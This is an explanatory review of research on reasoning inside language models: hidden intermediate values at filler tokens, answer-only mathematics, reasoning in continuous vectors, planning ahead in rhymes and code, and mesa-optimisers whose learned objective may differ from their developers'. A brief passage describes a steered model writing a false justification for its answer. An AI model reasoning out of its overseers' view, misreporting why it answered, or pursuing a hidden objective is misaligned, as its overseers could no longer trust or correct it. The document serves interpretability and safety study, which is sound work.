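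To read the hidden values, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network. They subtracted the average result over many questions, added up what remained, and ranked the words and numbers. They then gave the top 50 entries, without the question, to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guessed which values the first model had used.

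| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Hidden values ranked in top two | Hidden values found with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of an unnamed word | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
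| Letter of an unnamed word | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model answered correctly. For the equations, they refer to one value, the 81 in the example.

Sonnet's help makes the activations look more readable than they are. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek's lists with random ones, Sonnet still named both in 39% of cases. It probably worked them out from other entries, such as "tungsten", whose atomic number it could recall. Sonnet can evidently supply some numbers itself, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it selects from those in the list. The top-two column is a safer measure of what the activations directly reveal.

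The readings also show where a calculation fails. When DeepSeek answered a two-fact question wrongly, both facts usually still appeared at the filler positions but their sum did not, which means the model had recalled the facts without adding them.

To test whether the model uses the filler, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They copied the stored attention data for 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second question's possible answers, and the model gave it 13% of the time. For the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6% of the time. The dots therefore carry information specific to the question, but they are rarely enough to determine the answer, and the model can also work out the answer from the question itself.

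With filler, the intermediate values of the equations appear in the same order across the layers as they do without it, but at many positions. One would expect this if filler widens the computation without deepening it. This doesn't explain why the width helps so much with a chain of dependent steps. Perhaps several positions work through the same chain, so an error at any one of them does less harm.

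The hidden values in these tasks are easy to decode because each is a number or a name. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to such cases, and they did not test models trained to hide their calculations.

### Mathematics with only an answer

A score for unwritten mathematics depends on how the experimenters stop the model from writing out its reasoning. A model with its separate thinking mode turned off can still write steps in its ordinary reply. Brauer and colleagues used a stricter method, showing the model five solved examples that went straight from the question and filler to the answer, and ending the new prompt with "Answer:". For Kimi K2.5, which is trained to reason in writing, they also inserted an empty thinking section so that the model would treat its thinking as finished. It then solved 31% of the systems of equations without filler and 46% with it.

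Large open-weight models can sometimes carry out four chained operations without writing anything, though far from reliably. Ordinary mathematics problems also require a model to work out which operations to use. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares performance with and without a chain of thought on 800 school word problems from GSM8K and 800 competition problems from MATH.

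| Model | GSM8K, no chain of thought | GSM8K, chain of thought | MATH, no chain of thought | MATH, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 4.7% | 63.3% |

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, a chain of thought improved these models' scores by less than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that writing matters most when a problem requires many dependent steps. But written steps also add computation of every kind and lead the model to use familiar methods, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. On a programming test, a chain of thought lowered Qwen's score from 74% to 46%, which suggests that the form of the prompt can matter as much as the reasoning.

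These models are small, so their scores don't show what the leading models of 2026 can do without writing out their reasoning. Even the low scores may include some memorised answers, since both sets of problems have been public for years.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, suggest that small models often answer less accurately than their activations would allow. For each question, they found a direction in the activations that makes a correct answer more likely when the model answers directly. Across 25 tasks, these directions raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote a chain of thought. The model still wrote a short text, about a tenth as long as a chain of thought, so the test isn't strictly answer-only. Because each question needs its own direction, the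 result shows that a state leading to the right answer exists, but it doesn't show that the model could reach that state unaided.

### Models trained to reason in continuous vectors

Some developers remove the depth limit by changing the model so that it passes its last hidden state back as its next input instead of writing a token. This hidden state is a vector that can carry much more information than a word, and people can't read it directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if nobody can interpret these vectors, the opaque depth grows in proportion to their number, so ten vectors allow a hidden chain roughly ten times as long as one vector does.

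Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a model trained in this way uses the extra depth. They studied CODI, a method in which the same network learns both to write its steps and to replace them with a few vectors. Their main model had three layers and produced six vectors before each answer. Its task was to calculate

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first value is 6. The second is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the third is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

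With two steps, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value (5 in the example) from the vectors. The last input reached the answer by a separate route. Changing the second input lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered completely when they copied in activations from the original run at the start of the vectors. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate value. With three steps, both intermediate values appeared. With four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two, although the model had six vectors.

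The arithmetic may explain why the model can leave out the early steps. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31 (mod 50), so the rest of the calculation is the same for either. Of the 50 possible multipliers, 30 merge values like this. With a prime number in place of 50, only multiplying by 0 merges values, so almost every early input affects the answer. In tests with a prime, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became weak or unreadable.

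A design that allows many hidden steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to take them. Larger models, or models trained differently, might do better. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary language models, because CODI learned its hidden steps from written ones, and ordinary models don't get this training.

### Intermediate results in a "global workspace"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for unwritten intermediate results in an ordinary model, Claude. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the model stopped there. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the words the model produces later, averaged over many contexts. It therefore finds concepts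 the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. They compare it with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. In their account, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When they kept Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more demanding abilities. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. An intermediate result would have to be there for later layers to use it.

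If the model uses one representation to answer several kinds of question, that representation is more than a stored link between a question and its answer. The model still conversed normally, so the intervention is less likely to have damaged the whole network. But the lens is built around words, so it could miss intermediate results that have no short name.

Brauer and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and found the two facts and their sum at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens. The two lenses' accuracies differed by at most two percentage points. This supports the readings from filler tokens, though the newer lens added little on that task. Both lenses translate activations into words or numbers, so their agreement can't show how much reasoning takes another form.

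### Is reasoning mainly latent?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat reasoning as happening mainly in a sequence of hidden states, which the written text reflects only in part. It compares this hypothesis with two others. One is that reasoning happens mainly in the written text, and the other is that what matters is additional serial computation, whatever form it takes.

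Each hypothesis predicts that a different intervention will have the strongest effect. If the reasoning happens in the written text, changing a written step should change the answer. If the benefit comes from the added computation, meaningless steps should help about as much as meaningful ones. If the reasoning happens in hidden states, the answer should often be fixed before the model writes its reasons, and changing the hidden states should change the answer. Wang gives the most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal, and the least to probes and test scores. He concludes that the evidence favours hidden states as the default assumption, though not for every task.

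*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered a small model's activations towards "yes" while it answered a question about sport. The answer changed, and the model's written reasoning included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In this case, the text justified an answer that came from the activations. But on logic puzzles, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%, so written steps can also help a model reach the correct answer.

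Results with filler tokens support the first hypothesis better than the third, although Wang counts them as direct evidence for the third. Dots in a prompt add parallel computation but hardly any serial computation, and Brauer and colleagues' transplants show that the hidden states at the dots contain values specific to the question.

A common objection to claims of latent reasoning is that a correct answer without written reasoning may come from memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives this some support. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with their thinking modes off, and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. The models could still write steps in their replies, so the test does not isolate unwritten reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes an earlier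 suggestion that larger models may know more of the answers. However, it finds that the gap between correct answers and sound written reasoning is smaller in the largest and best models, which is evidence against that suggestion.

A model may plausibly have recalled the answers to public mathematics problems and questions about well-known facts instead of reasoning them out. Recall can't explain correct answers to equations with random numbers, or why copying the activations at a row of dots from one question to another makes the first question's answer more likely. The evidence for unwritten reasoning is therefore strongest for short calculations with new numbers.

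Wang accepts that written text can matter more when a task requires explicit intermediate steps. Some tasks require them because of the depth limit. If a problem needs more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform, and the model has neither memorised the answer nor found a parallel method, it has to write down some intermediate results to finish. It may still compute each step in its hidden states.

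## Testing whether a language model prepares words before it writes them

Attention draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so what a language model computes at one token can help it predict later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the result happens to be useful for predicting later tokens too.

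### Training a model that cannot prepare

Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because, when the model predicts a token badly, training changes the weights to improve the computation at that token and at every earlier token it drew on. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, which can still read earlier hidden states but are never trained to make those states more useful for later tokens. The difference in prediction error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

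They first tried this on an artificial task that requires preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n that is either 0 or 1, and it has to output

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

If the switch is 0, the model only has to repeat x_n. If it is 1, the model has to add up the sines for the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network can't easily compute all ten sines at the position where they are needed. Computing one at each position and adding them up later is easier, although sin(10x_n) is useless for the output at position n. The ordinary models learned to do this, and a probe could read sin(10x_n) after the first layer. Their error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was 1. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

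On ordinary text, the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary version, 3.40 for the myopic version, and 5.33 for a version that could not use any earlier tokens. The myopic version therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context (1.93 of 2.05) without being trained to prepare for later tokens. When they continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

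Even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards, and the training sequences were only 64 tokens long. The Pythia models had also already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of their gap may come from having to undo that training.

The myopia gap does not measure planning for a particular word. In the sine task, the model prepares only a value it needs for a later answer. A myopic model could also learn to plan a rhyme. People who write couplets choose words that lead up to the rhyme, so a model that guesses the rhyme can better predict the next word of their line. Because the guess would help immediately, it would count as a breadcrumb. To find out whether a model plans for a word, researchers have to look for a representation of that word in the activations and change it.

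### The carrot couplet

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, prepares words before it writes them. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They read its activations using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the model's computation from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable word or idea.

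Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", because "like a starving" leads to an animal rather than a habit. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that when the researchers inserted an unrelated word such as "green", the line ended in that word instead of a rhyme.

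Maar and colleagues object that this evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment. The method also requires training a transcoder, which takes days on a powerful processor even for a model of modest size.

The two candidate words may have been active simply because both rhyme with "grab it". The experiment does not show that the model searched by comparing the lines they would lead to.

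### From one example to a procedure

The same test can be applied to other models and other kinds of text:

1. Find a representation of a word that the model will write later.
2. Check that it is active well before that word, and that the word is not already in the prompt.
3. Suppress or replace the representation at the early point only, and let the model continue.
4. Check that the later word changes, and that the words before it change to fit the new ending.

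The last check distinguishes a plan from a prediction. If the "rabbit" features at the line break were only a prediction that the model stored and used at the end of the line, replacing "rabbit" with "habit" would change only the last word, giving "His hunger was like a starving habit". If the model also uses these features to choose the earlier words in the line, those words should change too.

A change in those words is evidence of planning only if the new words suit the new ending, because almost any strong edit to the activations will change what a model writes next. An edit towards "habit" might also make the model write about habits in general, which would put related words in the line even if the model had not planned the ending.

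The choice between "a" and "an" provides a cleaner test because it depends on the sound of the next word, not its topic. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that Qwen3 models that plan have features for a word such as "accountant", and that these features cause the model to write "an" instead of "a". But an article usually comes right before the word it depends on, so the test can only detect very short plans.

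### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a method that needs much less computation and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer from one family to another, they subtracted the average activations for lines in the first family from the average for lines in the second, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and used whichever layer and position worked best.

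In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one.

They also tested whether the words before the rhyme already favoured it. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model often chooses the original word, "trick", or a word that rhymes with it, the earlier words favoured that rhyme. All the models produced words from the original rhyme family more often than words from other families.

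The topic of the first line may explain part of this result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and the second line will probably stay on that subject, so it may well end in "light" without any planning. Steering is a better test because it leaves the first line unchanged, although a direction averaged over many lines may represent some of their topics as well as their rhyme.

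Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering the model at the question mark changed both the answer and the words before it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui reach a much narrower conclusion because they also ask where the model gets the rhyme from. If an edit at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, the model may be treating the line as if it ended in a different word and looking back at that word when it needs a rhyme, without having prepared anything. An edit at the line break leaves the last word unchanged, so if this edit changes the rhyme, the model must have copied the rhyme to the line break and used that copy.

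The researchers used pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". At a single token, they replaced one prompt's hidden states with the other's in all layers at once, then counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line. Each figure in the table comes from 100 completions.

| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the line break |
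|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relies on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, changing the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect fell sharply and the line break became the main influence on the rhyme, with its effect peaking at 63% at layer 33. They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Inserting only what these heads copy from the other rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads had no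 effect.

Size alone cannot explain why the other models don't do this, since Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B are larger. Yet in all three families, Ma and Rui's probes could read more information at the line break in larger models. In Gemma-3, the probe at the line break was more accurate than the one at the next token by 11 percentage points in the 1B model and 38 points in the 27B model. On ordinary text, by contrast, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing common words did.

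The patching results come from only five prompt pairs, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. The prompts also included the first words of the second line, and the score counts only the final rhyme, so the score doesn't show whether the words in between adapt to the new ending. The activations at the line break may represent only the sound the last word must have, whereas the features in Claude represented particular words.

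### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and checked the words in between. They used sparse autoencoders, which also split activations into features. Testing every feature at every token of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million tests, because the model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. They therefore kept only the 20,000 to 30,000 candidates needed to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. From these, they selected the ones that promote a later word and suppressed them in groups.

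Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met the criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Gemma seems to have chosen that word by combining features for sounds with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". So one model can improvise a good answer to a prompt for which another model plans.

The same model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues tested 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version solves. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. In one problem, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the name of the list, the model writes a comma and then the sorting rule, `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for "1" was active before the comma. When the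 researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule.

Another example suggests that the criteria are too generous. When asked to find the nth tetrahedral number, Gemma uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "2", Gemma wrote a faulty recursive program instead. But the earliest such feature was on the word "find", which comes before "tetrahedral" in the instructions. Gemma processes text from left to right, so this feature can't have been part of a plan for that formula. Suppressing it must have affected the program in some other way, perhaps by making the number 2 less likely in general.

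The base version of Gemma, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1% of the time. But the planned problems may be harder. On the tetrahedral task, the base version had features for "2" and also for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led the model to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

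### Model size

Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increases with size. On simple tasks such as choosing between "a" and "an", the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were less successful than the largest model but already had the beginnings of a planning mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering the models towards a chosen word in prose produced some planning, which increased with model size.

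The model size at which planning seems to begin depends largely on the test. Maar and colleagues find planning at 1 billion parameters, but they accept edits at the rhyme word, the last word of the first line, as evidence. Ma and Rui require information about the rhyme to have moved to the line break, and only one of their 14 models meets this condition. The two sets of results are mostly compatible, since both find that editing the rhyme word works in most models.

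Hanna and Ameisen require the representation both to cause the later word and to shape the text before it, which is closest to the full procedure. Their results for Qwen3 suggest that planning increases gradually with model size, but mainly for short plans. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the models in these studies were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the studies don't show how far the leading models of 2026 plan ahead.

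### How far ahead, and how many continuations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's early computation extends, and whether it includes continuations that the model doesn't write. They trained small models and compressed the hidden states for each prompt into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for the hidden state behind each later token, then calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

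I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is zero if neither code helps to predict the other. If each code has two equally likely values and the codes always match, each of the two matching pairs contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit.

For sentences from an artificial grammar, information about later tokens fell quickly, to about a fifth of its next-token value ten tokens further on. In a path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections between points and the model writes a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not fall steadily. On routes of four points, the hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. The second is next to the goal, so the model may work backwards, as Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer does when it moves up a tree.

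Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. For the problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the information about the unwritten correct route with the information about the decoy.

| Training | Route length | Information about unused route ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 4 points | 7.60 | 92% |
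| Several tokens ahead | 4 points | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token only | 6 points | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens ahead | 6 points | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore represent the unused correct route better than the decoy before they start writing. This does not require comparing the two correct routes, because working backwards from the goal would mark the points on both. The study also does not show that information about the unused route affects which route the models choose, because the researchers measured the hidden states but did not change them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of planning. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead made no consistent difference.

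### Plans that become firmer

A plan may also change as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B guess the heights of random people, one number after another. They collected 69 sequences of 60 numbers, each with a different starting value. At each comma, they fitted a regression that used the model's activations to predict the third number after it. The share of variation the regression explained rose as the sequences grew, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

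Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model produces itself, so the model is less certain how to continue and relies more on its general expectations. As it writes more, its plan shifts towards what the prompt asks for and then settles. An early plan would therefore be a poor guide to later text, even in a model that can plan.

A simpler explanation is that the sequences became repetitive. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to loops. In a loop, the current number is enough to predict later ones. To limit such patterns, the prompt asked for random people, but that doesn't guarantee independent guesses. Each regression also had thousands of activation values to fit and only 69 examples. The result shows that later numbers became more predictable, but it doesn't show that the model was following a plan, because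 the researchers did not change the activations.

A second experiment gave mixed evidence that unfamiliar text causes the false start. The models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then a list of 64 numbers they had produced themselves. If unfamiliar text is the cause, the first new number should be closer to the true average after the models' own numbers. For a true average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. But for averages of 30 and −30, Llama's error was larger after its own numbers, and none of the seven differences for Qwen was statistically significant.

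### Models that learn to write plans

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to write out a whole plan, such as a list of moves in a puzzle. Researchers can check the plan directly, but it is less clear whether the model has a world model, an internal representation of the situation and of what each action would do. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 9B with two standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between locations.

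The main training examples gave the start, the goal and a list of valid actions, but not the situations in between. The fine-tuned models reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the same size. Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained probes on the activations for that action. From the middle layers onwards, the probes distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. They also detected whether the arm was empty, but were much worse at detecting which block was on which. The models therefore seem to represent the situation only partially, though the uneven number of true and false cases may explain some of the difference.

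The probabilities the models assigned to actions were much less consistent. The table shows how often every valid action had a higher average probability than every invalid one. The last two columns show how often the models solved larger Blocksworld problems after training on problems with three to five blocks.

| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Solved with 6 blocks | Solved with 8 blocks |
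|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, never returning to an earlier situation | 36% | 33% | 53% | 6% |
| Efficient plans from a planning program | 9% | 4% | 59% | 14% |

A model trained only on efficient plans assigns nearly all the probability to one action. A valid but pointless action therefore gets almost as little probability as an impossible one, which explains the low scores in the last row. The probes can still distinguish valid actions from impossible ones, so these models represent the difference.

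The models trained on random actions were best at ranking valid actions first, but they solved none of the larger problems. The probes still separated valid from invalid actions on those problems, so a model can represent which actions are valid even when it can't find a sequence that reaches the goal.

Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use this representation when they write a plan. One could test this by editing the activations so that a covered block appears free, then checking whether the model tries to pick it up.

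## Deciding whether a network contains an internal optimiser

A network can form a plan and act on it without being an internal optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of an internal optimiser, which it called a mesa-optimizer. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for those that score well on an objective chosen by the developers. If the trained network also searches for actions that score well on some objective, it is an optimiser too, and its objective may differ from the developers'.

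Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so an agent that aims for red things earns the same reward as one that aims for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that aims for red things would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

### Three conditions

By the definition that Hubinger and colleagues give, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. To show that a trained network meets this definition, researchers have to establish three things:

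1. **Options.** The network has a space of candidates, such as routes or actions, and considers more than one of them.
2. **An objective.** Something inside the network measures how good a candidate is.
3. **Selection.** The network chooses a candidate because it scores well on that measure.

Finding a plan in a network doesn't establish any of these conditions, even if the plan is shown to control the agent's moves. The stored route may be the only candidate the network ever had, and a learned rule may have produced it without scoring anything.

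Competent behaviour doesn't show that a network contains an optimiser either. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective, which a network uses in its own search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. Every object has a behavioural objective, even if it is only the trivial one of behaving as it does.

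In the training mazes, an observer can't tell whether the agent aims for doors or for red things. The agent may also have no objective and simply follow the rule "turn towards anything red". The new maze would show that the agent goes to red things, but an agent following the rule would do the same. A better behavioural test would put a red object behind a long wall, so that the agent has to walk away from it before reaching it. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, because it computes its actions from that objective. Success would only hint at an optimiser, since a more complicated rule could include detours.

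### Where the definition is too strict or too vague

The definition fits ordinary search programs well. Leela's external search, for example, uses separate code for its moves, evaluations and selection rule. A trained network doesn't have to keep these parts separate. In the Sokoban agent, the strength of a path's activations may serve as both the plan and its score. If "explicitly represented" means that the score must be stored separately, the agent doesn't meet the definition, no matter how well it selects routes.

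The definition may also be too strict for its purpose. A large collection of heuristics could steer events steadily towards a harmful outcome without comparing any options, and it would be just as dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues recognise this problem. They are ultimately concerned about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search makes such coherence likely, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

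If read loosely, the definition covers too much. An image classifier scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. The labels could count as options and the scores as an objective, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally do not perform optimisation. One way to exclude them is to require that the score depend on a predicted outcome. A classifier's score for "cat" measures how well the label fits the picture, not what will happen if the classifier chooses it. This requirement is close to the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, but it also excludes some systems that researchers have called mesa-optimizers.

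### Gradient descent inside a transformer

One such system comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input to improve at a task while its weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that some transformers do this by running gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, inside the forward pass. The transformer would fit a small model to the examples and use it to predict the next item. The small model's parameters would exist only in the transformer's activations.

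The simplest version takes one step. Suppose the input contains examples that pair a number x_i with an answer y_i, and the small model multiplies its input by w. Its squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (y_i − w x_i)²

and the slope of this error is

dL/dw = −Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i

Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a step size η. If w starts at zero, the slope is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step gives

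w = η Σ y_i x_i

For a new input x_q, the small model then predicts

w x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

The last formula also works when the inputs are lists of numbers, in which case x_i · x_q is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Take the examples 1→2 and 2→4, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2. The prediction is

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The fitted value of w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so a single step has found the rule "double the number".

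An attention layer can calculate the same sum. It measures how well each earlier token matches the current one, multiplies each token's content by its match, and adds the results. If the match is x_i · x_q and the content is y_i, the output is the prediction above, apart from the factor η, which the layer's weights can supply. This holds exactly for linear attention, a simplified form. Standard attention differs because it first turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1.

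To find out whether training produces this calculation, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next observation in artificial sequences. Every sequence followed its own random rule, so a model could not succeed by memorising one rule in its weights. A trained network with one layer of linear attention carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Deeper networks learned to reduce the error from layer to layer while also rescaling the inputs to make the fitting easier.

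The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Von Oswald and colleagues compared models with three and seven layers to three and seven steps of the method they had derived, and the errors of both fell in almost the same way as sequences got longer. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the method to make the best predictions, not to imitate the transformers. Probes could also predict the next observation better from later layers than from earlier ones. But different algorithms can have similar errors, and probes would do better in later layers of any network that works out its answer gradually.

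An unusual mistake provides further support. The researchers gave the trained models ordinary example pairs written one after another, such as 1, 2, 2, 4 for the pairs 1→2 and 2→4. The models had learned to treat every two neighbours as an example, so they also counted the meaningless pair 2→2. Their predictions still improved with more examples, but were worse than they should have been. A standard fitting program that treated the sequence in the same way had a similar error curve. The learned procedure kept fitting neighbours after the task had changed, much like the agent that keeps looking for red things, though this mistake is harmless.

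### When training finds gradient descent

A network may be able to perform gradient descent even if training never produces the weights that do so. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether training produces such weights in one layer of linear attention, in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. Their sequences follow the rule x_(t+1) = W x_t, where x_t is a list of numbers and W is a table of multipliers drawn at random for each sequence.

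They proved that the trained layer performs one step of gradient descent from zero if the first observation meets certain statistical conditions. These hold, for example, if its entries are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and no extreme tails. The proof assumes that the layer's weights start with a simple diagonal structure, but simulations with random starting weights gave similar results.

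The resulting network can be very bad at its task. If the entries of the first observation come from a normal distribution, the trained layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next value, even after a long sequence.

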